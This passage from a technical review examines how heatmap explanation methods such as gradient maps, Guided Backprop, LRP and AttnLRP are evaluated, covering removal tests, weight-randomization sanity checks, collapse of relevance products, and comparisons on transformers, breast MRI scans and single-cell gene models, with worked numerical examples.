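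Song and colleagues use a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, to argue that these improvements are misleading. Blurring uses only the heatmap, not the network, so the blurred map cannot contain more information about the network than the original. They also construct an extreme case with two pixels, in which only the first determines the class. One heatmap marks whichever pixel the model treats as important, so it is completely informative about the model. A second heatmap always marks the first pixel, whatever the model, and gets the better ROAR result even though it contains no information about the model.

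The theorem implies that blurring a heatmap adds no information, but the blurred heatmap could still be a more accurate guide to the important regions than the speckled one. Similarly, averaging several readings of a faulty thermometer adds no information, yet the average is usually closer to the true temperature than a single reading. The result with random rectangles is stronger evidence of bias, because only the shape differs in that comparison.

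Because of this bias, a decomposition heatmap such as an LRP map smoothed by the flat rule could beat a speckled gradient map in ROAR or ROAD through its shape alone. The 2015 region perturbation test was less vulnerable because every method had to remove squares of the same size. But a smooth map still tends to pick adjacent squares, which together can cover a whole object.

### Replacement colours in breast scans

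*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) confirms that the details of a removal test can change its result. Poolpol and colleagues studied a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed patches in the order given by each heatmap and measured the area under the network's confidence curve, where lower values indicate a better heatmap.

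They removed the patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with black, white or the lowest intensity in the scan. The black and white values were far outside the range of the test scans. The fourth, attention masking, needed no replacement colour because it made the transformer ignore the patch.

| Ranking of the patches | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
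| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

All four methods use gradients inside the network to find the patches that matter for a class. None is a plain gradient map or a form of LRP, so the study does not compare those two, but it does show how much such comparisons can depend on the way patches are removed. All four methods were clearly better than random with attention masking, but close to random when patches were blacked out, with HiResCAM slightly worse.

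When patches were replaced with black, removing them in random order lowered the network's confidence almost as fast as following the best heatmap. Poolpol and colleagues attribute this to artefacts unlike anything in the training data, the same problem that Hooker and colleagues raised about photographs. They consider attention masking the most principled choice. Which of the two best methods ranked first also depended on the replacement, although the differences between them were small compared with the uncertainty in the figures.

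The researchers also found the comparison unfair because some heatmaps explain a particular class, while others show only which patches the network attends to in general. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, which removed the information about the predicted class, its result with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, only slightly better than random. Much of Grad-CAM's earlier advantage had therefore come from that class information.

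The network was right on only 57 per cent of the 116 test scans, and the study covers a single medical task. A heatmap can still be faithful to an inaccurate network, but the methods could rank differently on a more accurate network.

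## Tests that replace the trained weights with random ones

These tests replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and compute the heatmap again for the same image, whereas removal tests change the image and keep the network. Everything a network has learned is stored in its weights, so a heatmap that explains the trained network should change when they are replaced. If it stays the same, it cannot help anyone find out what the network learned.

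### Random weights and shuffled labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues randomized the weights in two ways. In cascading randomization, they started at the output and worked down one layer or block at a time until no trained weights remained. In independent randomization, they randomized the weights of a single layer and kept the others. They tested Inception v3 on photographs and smaller networks on handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST.

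The maps from before and after randomizing the weights were compared using several measures. The rank correlation, computed both with and without the signs of the pixel values, is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures patch by patch and is 1 if they are identical.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels instead of randomizing the weights, so that a picture of a 0 might have the label 7. They trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 per cent of these labels. Its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

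| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Changed | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed |
| Guided Backprop | Almost unchanged | Changed, but still marked most of the digit |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Kept the outline, lost the signs | Kept the outline, changed signs |

Grad-CAM produces a coarse map by weighting the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients. Grad-CAM and the noisy gradient map passed the test, while the much sharper Guided Backprop failed. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output, so a map can look convincing without depending on the network.

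The result for gradient × input depends on how one compares the maps. After the top layers of Inception v3 were randomized, the outline of a bird was still visible, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately. The outline comes from the pixel values. In a picture of a white digit on black, the background gets zero whatever the gradient, so the maps from two unrelated networks will match over most of the image. The epsilon rule is nearly equivalent to gradient × input and has the same problem.

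In the study's published results, the Guided Backprop maps stayed the same even when the whole network was random. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) traced this error to a bug that kept the maps identical when the early layers changed. With the bug fixed, the later layers, which decide between classes, still don't affect the maps.

### Guided Backprop as image recovery

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* why Guided Backprop depends so little on the class. At each ReLU, the method passes a derivative down only if the neuron is on and the derivative is positive.

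Suppose an image patch of two pixels has the values (2, 0), and four filters have the weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The patch activates only the first two filters. If both contribute to the class score with a weight of 1, the gradient is the sum of the two filters, (2, 0), which equals the patch. If they contribute with weights of 1 and −1, the gradient is (0, 2), which does not resemble the patch.

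With hundreds of random filters, the active ones point roughly towards the input patch on average. Guided Backprop adds up only the active filters with positive weights to the score, so it reproduces the patch. The gradient also includes active filters with negative weights, so the patch-like part that the two groups share cancels. Nie and colleagues proved that in a random network with one convolutional layer and enough filters, Guided Backprop approximately returns the input image for every class, while the gradient map is approximately random noise.

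Small filters make the recovery easy, because the network has to reproduce only a small patch at a time. In tests with random weights, a convolutional network with 64 filters produced a clearer image than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons.

After training, the map recovers only part of the image. Filters in the first layer learn to detect edges, so patches without edges disappear from the map, and later layers remove more of the background, which makes the map look clean. When the researchers kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16 but randomized the fully connected layers above them, the Guided Backprop map looked almost the same as for the fully trained network. The blank background therefore shows what the convolutional layers filter out, regardless of the class being explained.

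They also compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The gradient maps differed far more than those from Guided Backprop. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the Guided Backprop map hardly changed. This test is weaker evidence that the gradient map follows the class, since Smilkov and colleagues found that derivatives also change considerably under faint random noise that leaves the label unchanged.

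### Products of nonnegative matrices

Sixt and colleagues found that many forms of LRP fail for a different reason. Under the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, each layer's backward step multiplies the relevance by a matrix Z. Its entry in row j and column k is the fraction of upper neuron k's relevance that goes to lower neuron j. No fraction is negative, and each column adds up to 1. For L layers, the heatmap is

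R = Z1 · Z2 · … · ZL · v,

where Z1 belongs to the lowest layer and v contains the score of the chosen class and zeros for the other classes.

Suppose there are two pixels, two neurons in every layer and two classes, each with a score of 1. Let every layer have the matrix

Z = [0.8  0.3; 0.2  0.7],

with the semicolon separating the rows. Explaining the first class picks out the first column of the product, and explaining the second class picks out the second.

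| Layers | Map for the first class | Map for the second class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.30, 0.70) |
| 2 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.45, 0.55) |
| 3 | (0.65, 0.35) | (0.525, 0.475) |
| 10 | (0.6004, 0.3996) | (0.5994, 0.4006) |

The maps mark different pixels with one layer but are nearly identical with ten. Adding a layer at the top replaces each column of the product with a weighted average of the old columns, so the columns move closer together. In the limit, the matrix has rank one, meaning all its columns are multiples of a single column. The vector v can then change the brightness or overall sign of the map but not its pattern.

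The same example shows why random upper layers make little difference. After nine layers, the entries of the two columns differ by only 0.002. If the tenth matrix is replaced, any other matrix of nonnegative fractions averages these nearly identical columns in a different way.

Sixt and colleagues proved that such products converge to rank one if the matrices approach a limit with no zero columns and no two columns at right angles. Convolutional layers meet this condition less directly, because each neuron is connected only to a small patch. Relevance first loses its detail within each region, and differences between regions fade more slowly.

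Negative fractions can prevent the collapse. Suppose the columns of Z are (2, −1) and (−1, 2), as they could be under the basic rule. Each column also adds up to 1. After ten layers, the map is (29525, −29524) for the first class and (−29524, 29525) for the second. The two maps are still easy to tell apart, but each now consists of huge values with opposite signs.

#### Which methods collapse

To measure the collapse in real networks, the researchers replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two different random vectors and passed each back through the network. They then calculated the cosine of the angle between the results, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. They used 200 images for each of three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network for CIFAR-10.

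The alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which deep Taylor decomposition also uses in its hidden layers, and PatternNet converged fastest. Even in the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the median cosine similarity for the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 exceeded 0.999999. The rule with α = 2 and β = 1 and PatternAttribution also converged, but more slowly. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50. Larger values of α and β avoided convergence but gave noisy maps.

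The basic rule passed, as expected from its equivalence to gradient × input. So did methods that use the unmodified gradient, such as integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and methods that only alter the input, such as occlusion. DeepLIFT was the only modified backward method that passed. It keeps positive and negative relevance separate but lets each influence the other. When the researchers removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged as well, which is good evidence that the negative terms had prevented convergence.

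Guided Backprop, deconvolution and Rectified Gradient also failed the random-weight test. They apply a ReLU or a threshold during the backward pass, so that pass is not a product of fixed matrices and the theorem does not cover them.

The converging methods can produce nearly the same map for different classes. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from the α = 1, β = 0 rule were almost indistinguishable on VGG-16. The SSIM between maps for the correct class and a random class was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. This failure is hard to notice in photographs with a single object, because a map that always marks the most prominent object will usually mark the right one.

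The same rule did very well on CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark of questions about rendered scenes. The two results are compatible because the theorem concerns different outputs for the same image and question. A new question changes the activations as well as the output, and the matrices depend on the activations, so the map can still move from one object to another.

### Mixed rules

Defenders of LRP usually argue that different layers can use different rules. The recipe from Kohlbrenner and colleagues keeps the alpha-beta rule out of the fully connected layers, and in their photograph of a dog and a cat it marked the correct animal for each class. Guided Backprop, PatternAttribution and the uniform alpha-beta rule marked much the same areas for both classes. The basic rule did too, even though it avoids convergence, so avoiding convergence does not guarantee a useful map.

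Sixt and colleagues tested the mixture and accepted only part of this defence. On VGG-16, randomizing the upper layers did change the maps. The relevance entering the convolutional layers could make one region brighter and another darker, but the detail within each region stayed much the same. A user could learn from such a map that the evidence for "cat" lies on the cat, but not whether the fur or the ears matter for that class.

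On ResNet-50, the mixture did not prevent the global collapse. That network has a single fully connected layer, and averaging over the last feature maps gives every location the same gradient. The remaining relevance then passes through many convolutional layers under the alpha-beta rule. Whether the mixture prevents the collapse therefore depends on the network and on how many of its layers use a rule with enough negative relevance.

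### The case against ranking methods this way

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped develop LRP, argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that researchers have read too much into the weight test. They began with two tests that gave conflicting results. On three photograph classifiers, Guided Backprop and several forms of LRP did worse than gradient maps, gradient × input and integrated gradients in the weight test, but much better when the team blurred the highest-ranked regions of each photograph and measured how far the class probability fell.

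#### Noise lowers the similarity

One reason for the conflict is that noise improves the result of the weight test. For two maps A and B, SSIM contains the factor

2σAB / (σA² + σB²),

apart from small constants, where σA² and σB² are the variances within a patch and σAB is the covariance. Two unrelated noisy maps have a covariance of about zero, and so an SSIM near zero, the best possible result if negative covariances are excluded.

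Suppose a method draws the same picture for every network and adds new random noise each time, with nine times the picture's variance. If the average brightness stays the same, the SSIM between two of its maps is about 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Without the noise it would be 1. The picture doesn't depend on the network in either case, but the method fails the randomization test only when the noise is left out.

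Binder and colleagues proved similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between normalized maps. Unrelated maps with an average of zero have a mean squared difference of 2, and the gradient and integrated gradients came close to this value in their experiments. A gradient map depends on the weights, so it should pass the test. But its low similarity score reflects both this dependence and noise, and the test cannot separate them.

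#### Random upper layers leave much unchanged

They also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the upper layers are random. If the trained lower layers do not respond to a patch of water, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, and the patch should stay blank. When they randomized VGG-16 above its twelfth layer and used a mixture of LRP rules, the surface of a lake and the grass on a golf course remained mostly irrelevant, while the outline of a fish, the flagstick and the ball stayed visible.

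Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose that a neuron with random weights receives two equally large groups of inputs, and that every input in one group is ten times as large as those in the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it with a probability of

1/2 − arctan(10)/π ≈ 0.03.

If the weak group has nine times as many members, the probability is still only about 0.09. The regions with the strongest activations therefore tend to dominate the map before and after randomization, but the random weights can flip their signs. This is a good reason to compare signed maps, and Binder and colleagues cite an earlier note in which integrated gradients passed the test once the signs were kept.

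Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When the researchers randomized one layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes were still clearly correlated with the original scores, because much of the signal had bypassed the layer. A faithful map should then also stay similar to the original map.

They conclude that one can use the test to check whether a method responds to the weights at all, but not to rank methods that do. Their argument is convincing and removes one apparent advantage of gradient maps, but it does not justify the rules that collapse. Comparing the maps for two classes changes no weights, so unchanged lower layers cannot explain identical maps for "cat" and "dog" when the network uses different evidence for each. Good removal scores do not justify these rules either, since a map of the most prominent object can score well on photographs with only one object.

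#### A version that compares complexity

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, still lists the weight test as a measure of fidelity. Some researchers now use a cheaper version. As *REPEAT* (2024) describes it, this version randomizes the whole network at once and asks whether the new map is more complex than the old one. With ξ for the complexity of a map, *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the score as

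(ξrandom − ξtrained) / ξtrained,

where a high positive value is good.

A method that outputs pure noise would score about zero, so the test no longer rewards noise. But Guided Backprop could still score well. In the experiments by Nie and colleagues, it reproduced every fine detail of the image when VGG-16 had random weights, but only part of the image when VGG-16 was trained. Randomizing the weights therefore made its map more complex for reasons unrelated to the class.

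### Stability and sensitivity to the class

In the ten-layer examples above, nonnegative fractions gave a map without extreme values that did not depend on the class, while signed fractions gave distinct maps for different classes but with enormous values. Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, measure both failures at once. For each image, they compute the heatmap of every class, divide each map by its total and use the results as the columns of a matrix.

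The singular values σ1 ≥ σ2 ≥ … of this matrix measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. If every value except σ1 is zero, the matrix has rank one and all classes get the same pattern. If σ1 is large, some small change at the output can cause a large change in the heatmap, so the researchers define stability as 1/σ1. They define sensitivity as √(σ1² + σ2² + …) and multiply the two to get a combined score. Three small matrices illustrate this score.

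| Columns of the matrix | Stability | Sensitivity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.4) | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (2, −1) and (−1, 2) | 0.33 | 3.16 | 1.05 |

The collapsed matrix gets the lowest possible score, and the one with opposing values scores only slightly higher. The middle matrix, which gives each class its own pixel without large negative values, gets the highest score possible for two classes. The sensitivity column alone would be misleading, because large values raise it whether or not they reflect real differences between the classes.

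The gamma rule allows a gradual move between the two failures. For one layer, let c be the largest ratio of negative to positive contributions at any active neuron. Maeß and colleagues proved that the layer can increase the total absolute relevance by a factor of at most

1 + 2c / (1 − c + γ).

With c = 0.5, the factor is 3 for γ = 0 and 1.67 for γ = 1. Over ten such layers, raising γ from 0 to 1 lowers the limit from 59,049 to 165. A larger γ therefore suppresses noise quickly in a deep network, but it also brings the rule closer to the one that collapses.

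LRP had its best combined score at γ = 0.04 in two experiments with 100 images each, one using VGG-16 on ImageNet and the other an 11-layer network on handwritten digits. On VGG-16, γ = 0.005 gave noisy maps that differed between classes, and γ = 0.3 gave smooth maps that differed much less. More smoothing in SmoothGrad also raised stability and lowered sensitivity.

On photographs, LRP did worse on the combined score than the other two methods, reaching 1.24 with its best setting, compared with 1.26 for integrated gradients and 1.31 for SmoothGrad. On the digits, LRP did best with 1.18, compared with 1.14 for integrated gradients and 1.00 for SmoothGrad. The study did not include plain gradient maps.

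The best value of γ also depended on the test. When the researchers removed the highest-ranked 5 per cent of each photograph and filled the gaps from neighbouring pixels, LRP did best at γ = 0.3, the value at which its maps distinguished classes least well. On the digits, LRP did best on the same test at γ = 0.07.

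## Evidence from transformers

Most of the tests so far used convolutional networks, but many current image classifiers and nearly all language models are transformers. A vision transformer such as ViT-B/16 cuts a photograph into 16 × 16 pixel patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In a language model, the tokens are words or pieces of words. Gradient maps work on transformers without adjustment, because the score still has a derivative with respect to every input. LRP needs new rules, and its results depend on which ones researchers choose.

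### Attention, softmax and layer normalization

An attention layer lets tokens exchange information. It multiplies every token by trained weights to get three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. It then compares the query of token j with the key of every token i, turns the results into attention weights and uses these to average the values:

Zji = qj · ki / √d,  Aji = exp(Zji) / Σm exp(Zjm),  oj = Σi Aji · vi.

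Here d is the length of a query. The middle formula is the softmax, which makes each token's attention weights add up to one.

The LRP rules for ReLU networks divide a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to each input times a fixed weight. In an attention layer, the weight Aji itself depends on the input, so the output is a product of two changing quantities. Gradient × input counts such a product twice. For f = x1·x2 at (2, 3), the output is 6, but the method assigns 6 to each input, for a total of 12.

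The softmax causes a different problem. A ReLU without a bias outputs zero when its inputs are zero. But a softmax of n equal numbers outputs 1/n for each, even if they are all zero, so part of the output does not come from any input.

Layer normalization subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by the standard deviation. The lists (1, 3) and (2, 6) both become (−1, 1). If the score depends on x only through such a layer, then f(t·x) = f(x) for any positive t. The argument that made gradient × input add up to the score in bias-free ReLU networks now gives

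Σi xi · ∂f/∂xi = 0,

whatever the score is. Holding the standard deviation fixed during the backward pass solves this problem, because the layer is then linear.

Transformers also need information about each token's position, since attention alone ignores order. According to *Revisiting LRP* (2025), earlier LRP methods for transformers overlooked this information and therefore violated conservation. The paper proposes treating each token and its position as a pair, with rules that also assign relevance to the position.

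### CP-LRP and AttnLRP

Ali and colleagues introduced **CP-LRP** in 2022. It holds the attention weights fixed during the backward pass, so the attention layer's output is an ordinary weighted sum of the values. All the relevance goes to the values and none to the queries and keys.

Achtibat and colleagues objected in 2024 that this ignores how the network arrived at its attention weights. A word such as "not" might matter mainly because it changes which other words receive attention. Their method, **AttnLRP**, gives half of the relevance to the attention weights and half to the values. It passes the first half back through the softmax using a Taylor expansion, which gives

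R(Zi) = Zi · ( R(Ai) − Ai · Σm R(Am) ),

and then divides the result equally between the queries and the keys.

Suppose a token gives two other tokens attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their values are the single numbers 3 and 1. The output is 2.4 + 0.2 = 2.6, and suppose its relevance is also 2.6. CP-LRP assigns relevances of 2.4 and 0.2 to the two values. AttnLRP splits each of these amounts equally between the value and its attention weight, so the values receive 1.2 and 0.1, and so do the weights. If the softmax inputs are 1.386 and 0, AttnLRP assigns them relevances of 0.22 and 0.

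The softmax step thus received a relevance of 1.3 and passed on only 0.22. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes AttnLRP's rules as conserving relevance at each step, but the example shows that the softmax rule does not. The rule also gives different relevances when the same constant is added to both softmax inputs, even though the attention weights stay the same. Adding 1 changes the relevances from 0.22 and 0 to 0.38 and −0.16.

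### Implementation invariance

Two networks can compute the same function in different ways. A method satisfies **implementation invariance** if it always gives such networks the same heatmap. Gradient maps and integrated gradients satisfy it because they depend only on the function.

You et al. showed that AttnLRP can assign different relevance to the inputs of the same function, depending on how the network computes it. Their example is the function x1·x2·x3 at the input (2, 3, 4), where the score is 24. A network can multiply x1 by x2 first or x2 by x3 first. AttnLRP divides the relevance equally at each multiplication, so the input multiplied last gets half of the total. The table compares AttnLRP's shares with those from other methods, using zero as the baseline and as the value of a removed input.

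| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, (x1·x2)·x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AttnLRP, x1·(x2·x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Gradient × input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Removing one input at a time | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

You and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by applying a rule to a larger block of the attention layer at once. For example, dividing the triple product in a single step would give each input 8, regardless of where the brackets are placed.

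Some of the rules for ReLU networks have the same weakness. In the earlier example f = x1 − x2 at (3, 2), the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 gave x1 a share of 1 and x2 a share of 0. A network could also compute this score as (x1 + x2) − 2·x2, with one hidden neuron for each term. The rule then gives the whole score to the neuron x1 + x2 and divides it into 0.6 for x1 and 0.4 for x2.

You et al. also tested AttnLRP on two networks trained on small images of handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied the queries, keys and values in a different order. The correlation between their AttnLRP maps was 0.79, compared with 1 for integrated gradients. Neither network had a softmax. In an ordinary attention layer, the softmax between the two multiplications prevents this simple reordering, and the experiment does not show how large the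 problem is there.

If a heatmap is supposed to show which inputs the output depends on, two networks with identical outputs for every input should have the same heatmap. A defender of LRP could argue that their heatmaps may differ because LRP is meant to explain the steps of a computation as well as its result.

### Leaving out one word at a time

Leave-one-out measures how much the score falls when a single input is missing. It satisfies implementation invariance but requires a separate run of the network for every input. You et al. used it as a reference for BERT, a 12-layer language model, on two sentiment tasks, SST (single sentences from film reviews) and IMDB (whole reviews). They hid each token from the attention layers in turn and compared the changes in the score with the heatmaps.

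They also ran two removal tests, one removing tokens from most to least relevant and the other from least to most relevant. In the table, "removal gap" is the result for removing the least relevant first minus the result for removing the most relevant first, so higher is better. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers and ignores the value vectors.

| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, removal gap | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, removal gap |
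|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

Both forms of LRP beat integrated gradients by a wide margin on every measure. This is good evidence that LRP is better than one gradient-based decomposition, but You and colleagues did not test a plain gradient map.

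CP-LRP matched leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did on SST and only slightly better on IMDB. The paper says that CP-LRP does worse than AttnLRP in removal tests, but in its reported results, AttnLRP did slightly better on SST and CP-LRP did better on IMDB.

You et al. blame AttnLRP's weaker match on its softmax rule. The rule uses a Taylor expansion that assumes attention changes linearly with its inputs, which fails for large changes. If two tokens both have a softmax input of 10, each gets an attention weight of 0.5. Lowering one input to 0 reduces that token's weight by almost 0.5, to nearly 0. A linear estimate from the derivative gives a fall of 2.5, which is impossible because attention weights lie between 0 and 1.

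To locate the error, they switched individual layers of BERT from AttnLRP's treatment to CP-LRP's. On SST, switching the last six layers raised the correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.55, while switching the first six raised it only to 0.29. They conclude that the softmax rule is most harmful in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results fit this conclusion less well. Switching only the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and the best result, 0.30, came from switching the first seven to nine layers.

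Leave-one-out is an imperfect reference because it misses inputs that can replace each other. For example, the score 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) is 1 at (1, 1). Removing either input leaves it at 1, so leave-one-out gives both inputs zero, although removing both lowers the score to 0. A long review often contains several words that express the same opinion. This may be why the leave-one-out ranking had less than half the removal gap of either LRP method on IMDB, where the researchers removed tokens in blocks of 16.

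### Thirteen methods on eight image networks

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 heatmap methods on the convolutional network ResNet-50 and seven newer networks based wholly or partly on transformers. It used 1,000 ImageNet photographs with an outline of the object in each.

The pointing game checks whether the highest value in the heatmap falls inside a box around the object. The boxes are large, so a random point succeeds 61 per cent of the time. Energy on the object, a stricter measure, is the fraction of the heatmap's total that falls within the object's exact outline. A random map scores 0.18. Instability measures how much the heatmap changes when the image changes slightly. The table gives some of the results for ViT-B/16, the only network on which the researchers ran AttnLRP.

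| Method | Pointing game | Energy on the object | Instability | Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.65 | 0.30 | 2.69 | −0.027 | −0.050 |
| Gradient × input | 0.64 | 0.31 | 3.29 | −0.019 | −0.083 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 | not measured | 1.11 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.70 | −0.004 | −0.034 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | not measured | 0.93 | −0.009 | −0.025 |
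| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.56 | 1.94 | −0.001 | 0.013 |

AttnLRP clearly beat the gradient map on the pointing game and on stability. The gradient map's highest value fell in the box little more often than a random point would. But SmoothGrad, which only averages gradients, did slightly better than AttnLRP on both measures. Gradient × input and integrated gradients did no better than the gradient map on the pointing game. These results therefore do not show that decomposition is better in general.

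The energy scores measure how much of each map's energy lies on the object rather than the background. On ResNet-50, the gradient map scored 0.44, well above the random level, but more than half of its energy was still outside the object's outline. Gradient × input scored the same, so multiplying by the pixel values did not help. No method scored above 0.60 on any network. AttnLRP has no energy score, and its pointing-game result shows only where the map's highest value was, not how much of the rest lay on the background.

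#### Faithfulness scores near zero

Both faithfulness measures compare the heatmap's values with the change in the output when pixels are altered. On ViT-B/16, AttnLRP and the gradient map scored close to zero on both. The faithfulness correlation used 20 trials per photograph, each altering 224 pixels, less than half a per cent of the image. Correlations based on 20 trials would vary by about 1/√19 ≈ 0.23 between photographs even if the heatmap were unrelated to the network, and the observed variation was 0.22 to 0.25.

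Patch size may help explain the poor result. ViT-B/16 divides the image into 196 patches, so 224 random pixels average about one per patch. Every random selection then affects the whole image in much the same way, so the output should change by a similar amount each time. The near-zero scores are therefore weak evidence against any particular heatmap.

The researchers found no difference between methods on the faithfulness correlation (p = 0.57), and the result for the faithfulness estimate was inconclusive after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055).

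#### One network for AttnLRP

The statistical tests required results from all eight networks, so they excluded AttnLRP. AttnLRP's lead of 0.18 over the gradient map on the pointing game is too large to be explained by the choice of the 1,000 photographs. But it may not hold for other networks, because the rankings of methods on any two networks had an average correlation of only 0.35. Grad-CAM, for example, scored 1.00 on the pointing game with one transformer and 0.55, which is worse than chance, with another.

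Nishankar and colleagues did not apply AttnLRP to the other networks because the available software had no specific rules for those networks' forms of attention, and they preferred no result to one from an unsuitable rule. They also could not run a standard LRP program on the transformers, so the study has no LRP results for the other networks.

### Gene expression in single cells

*Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) compares heatmap methods on transformers that identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. Each gene takes the place of a word. The researchers removed genes in order of relevance and measured the removal gap, as You and colleagues did for text. They tested two adapted language models from the Cell2Sentence family and scGPT, a model designed for gene data.

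| Method | Cell2Sentence (Pythia) | Cell2Sentence (Gemma) | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, attention weights fixed | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP, AttnLRP rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient × input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Attention rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |
| Random | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

LRP did best on all three models, though integrated gradients came close on the Pythia model. Gradient × input did worse than a random ranking on both Cell2Sentence models. As the simple examples at the start of this section suggest, it is a poor way to divide a transformer's score among its inputs.

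The researchers used the same test to choose the LRP rules for each model, which favours LRP in the comparison. Even the weaker of the two LRP versions in the table beat every other method on each model, so LRP's lead does not depend on choosing between them. But the researchers also selected other rules for each model and did not tune the other methods comparably. The study did not include a plain gradient map.

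A separate experiment checked the relevance scores more directly. A combined model predicted how altering one gene would affect the others, and LRP assigned relevance to the input that identified the altered gene. Removing this input changed the predictions in good agreement with the relevance, with a rank correlation of 0.81 ignoring signs. Switching from AttnLRP to fixed attention weights in part of the model hardly changed the order of the genes, with rank correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 in two versions of the analysis.

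They also simulated cells with known regulatory links between genes. LRP relevance for individual genes identified direct links only modestly better than chance and did not show whether a link increased or decreased a gene's activity. Hiding those genes from the model identified the links no better, so the model may not have learned them, in which case a faithful explanation would not reveal them.

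### Why the results differ

LRP did far better in the tests on text and genes than in the faithfulness tests on photographs. One likely reason is that a word or gene carries more information than a pixel. Removing the most relevant words can change a sentence's meaning, while altering scattered pixels barely changes a photograph.

The studies also treat signs differently. The removal tests on text and genes ranked inputs by signed relevance, whereas Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every heatmap before scoring it. Suppose three words contribute 5, −3 and 1 to a sentence's score of 3, and removing a word lowers the score by exactly its contribution. Ranking the words by signed contribution then gives an average removal gap of 5.33, and ranking them by absolute value gives half that, 2.67.

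LRP's results also depend on the choice of rules. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues selected rules for each model, and their best choice for attention on the Gemma model was not the best on the other two. Nishankar and colleagues used the published AttnLRP recipe without tuning it, so their results measure that recipe on one image network and leave open how well LRP could perform with other rules.

### Bounds on the size of relevance

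Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2026), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, studied how large relevance can become on its way back through a network. For the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 + β, they start with a relevance of 1 at the output and prove that after t layers the positive relevance adds up to at most

2^(t−1) · (1 + β)^t,

and the negative relevance to no less than

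−2^(t−1) · β · (1 + β)^(t−1).

Neither limit depends on the network's weights, whereas the usual limit on the size of a gradient is the product of the sizes of all the layers' weight matrices. Doubling every weight in a ten-layer ReLU network without biases makes every derivative 1,024 times as large, but it doesn't change the fractions that the alpha-beta rule uses to divide relevance.

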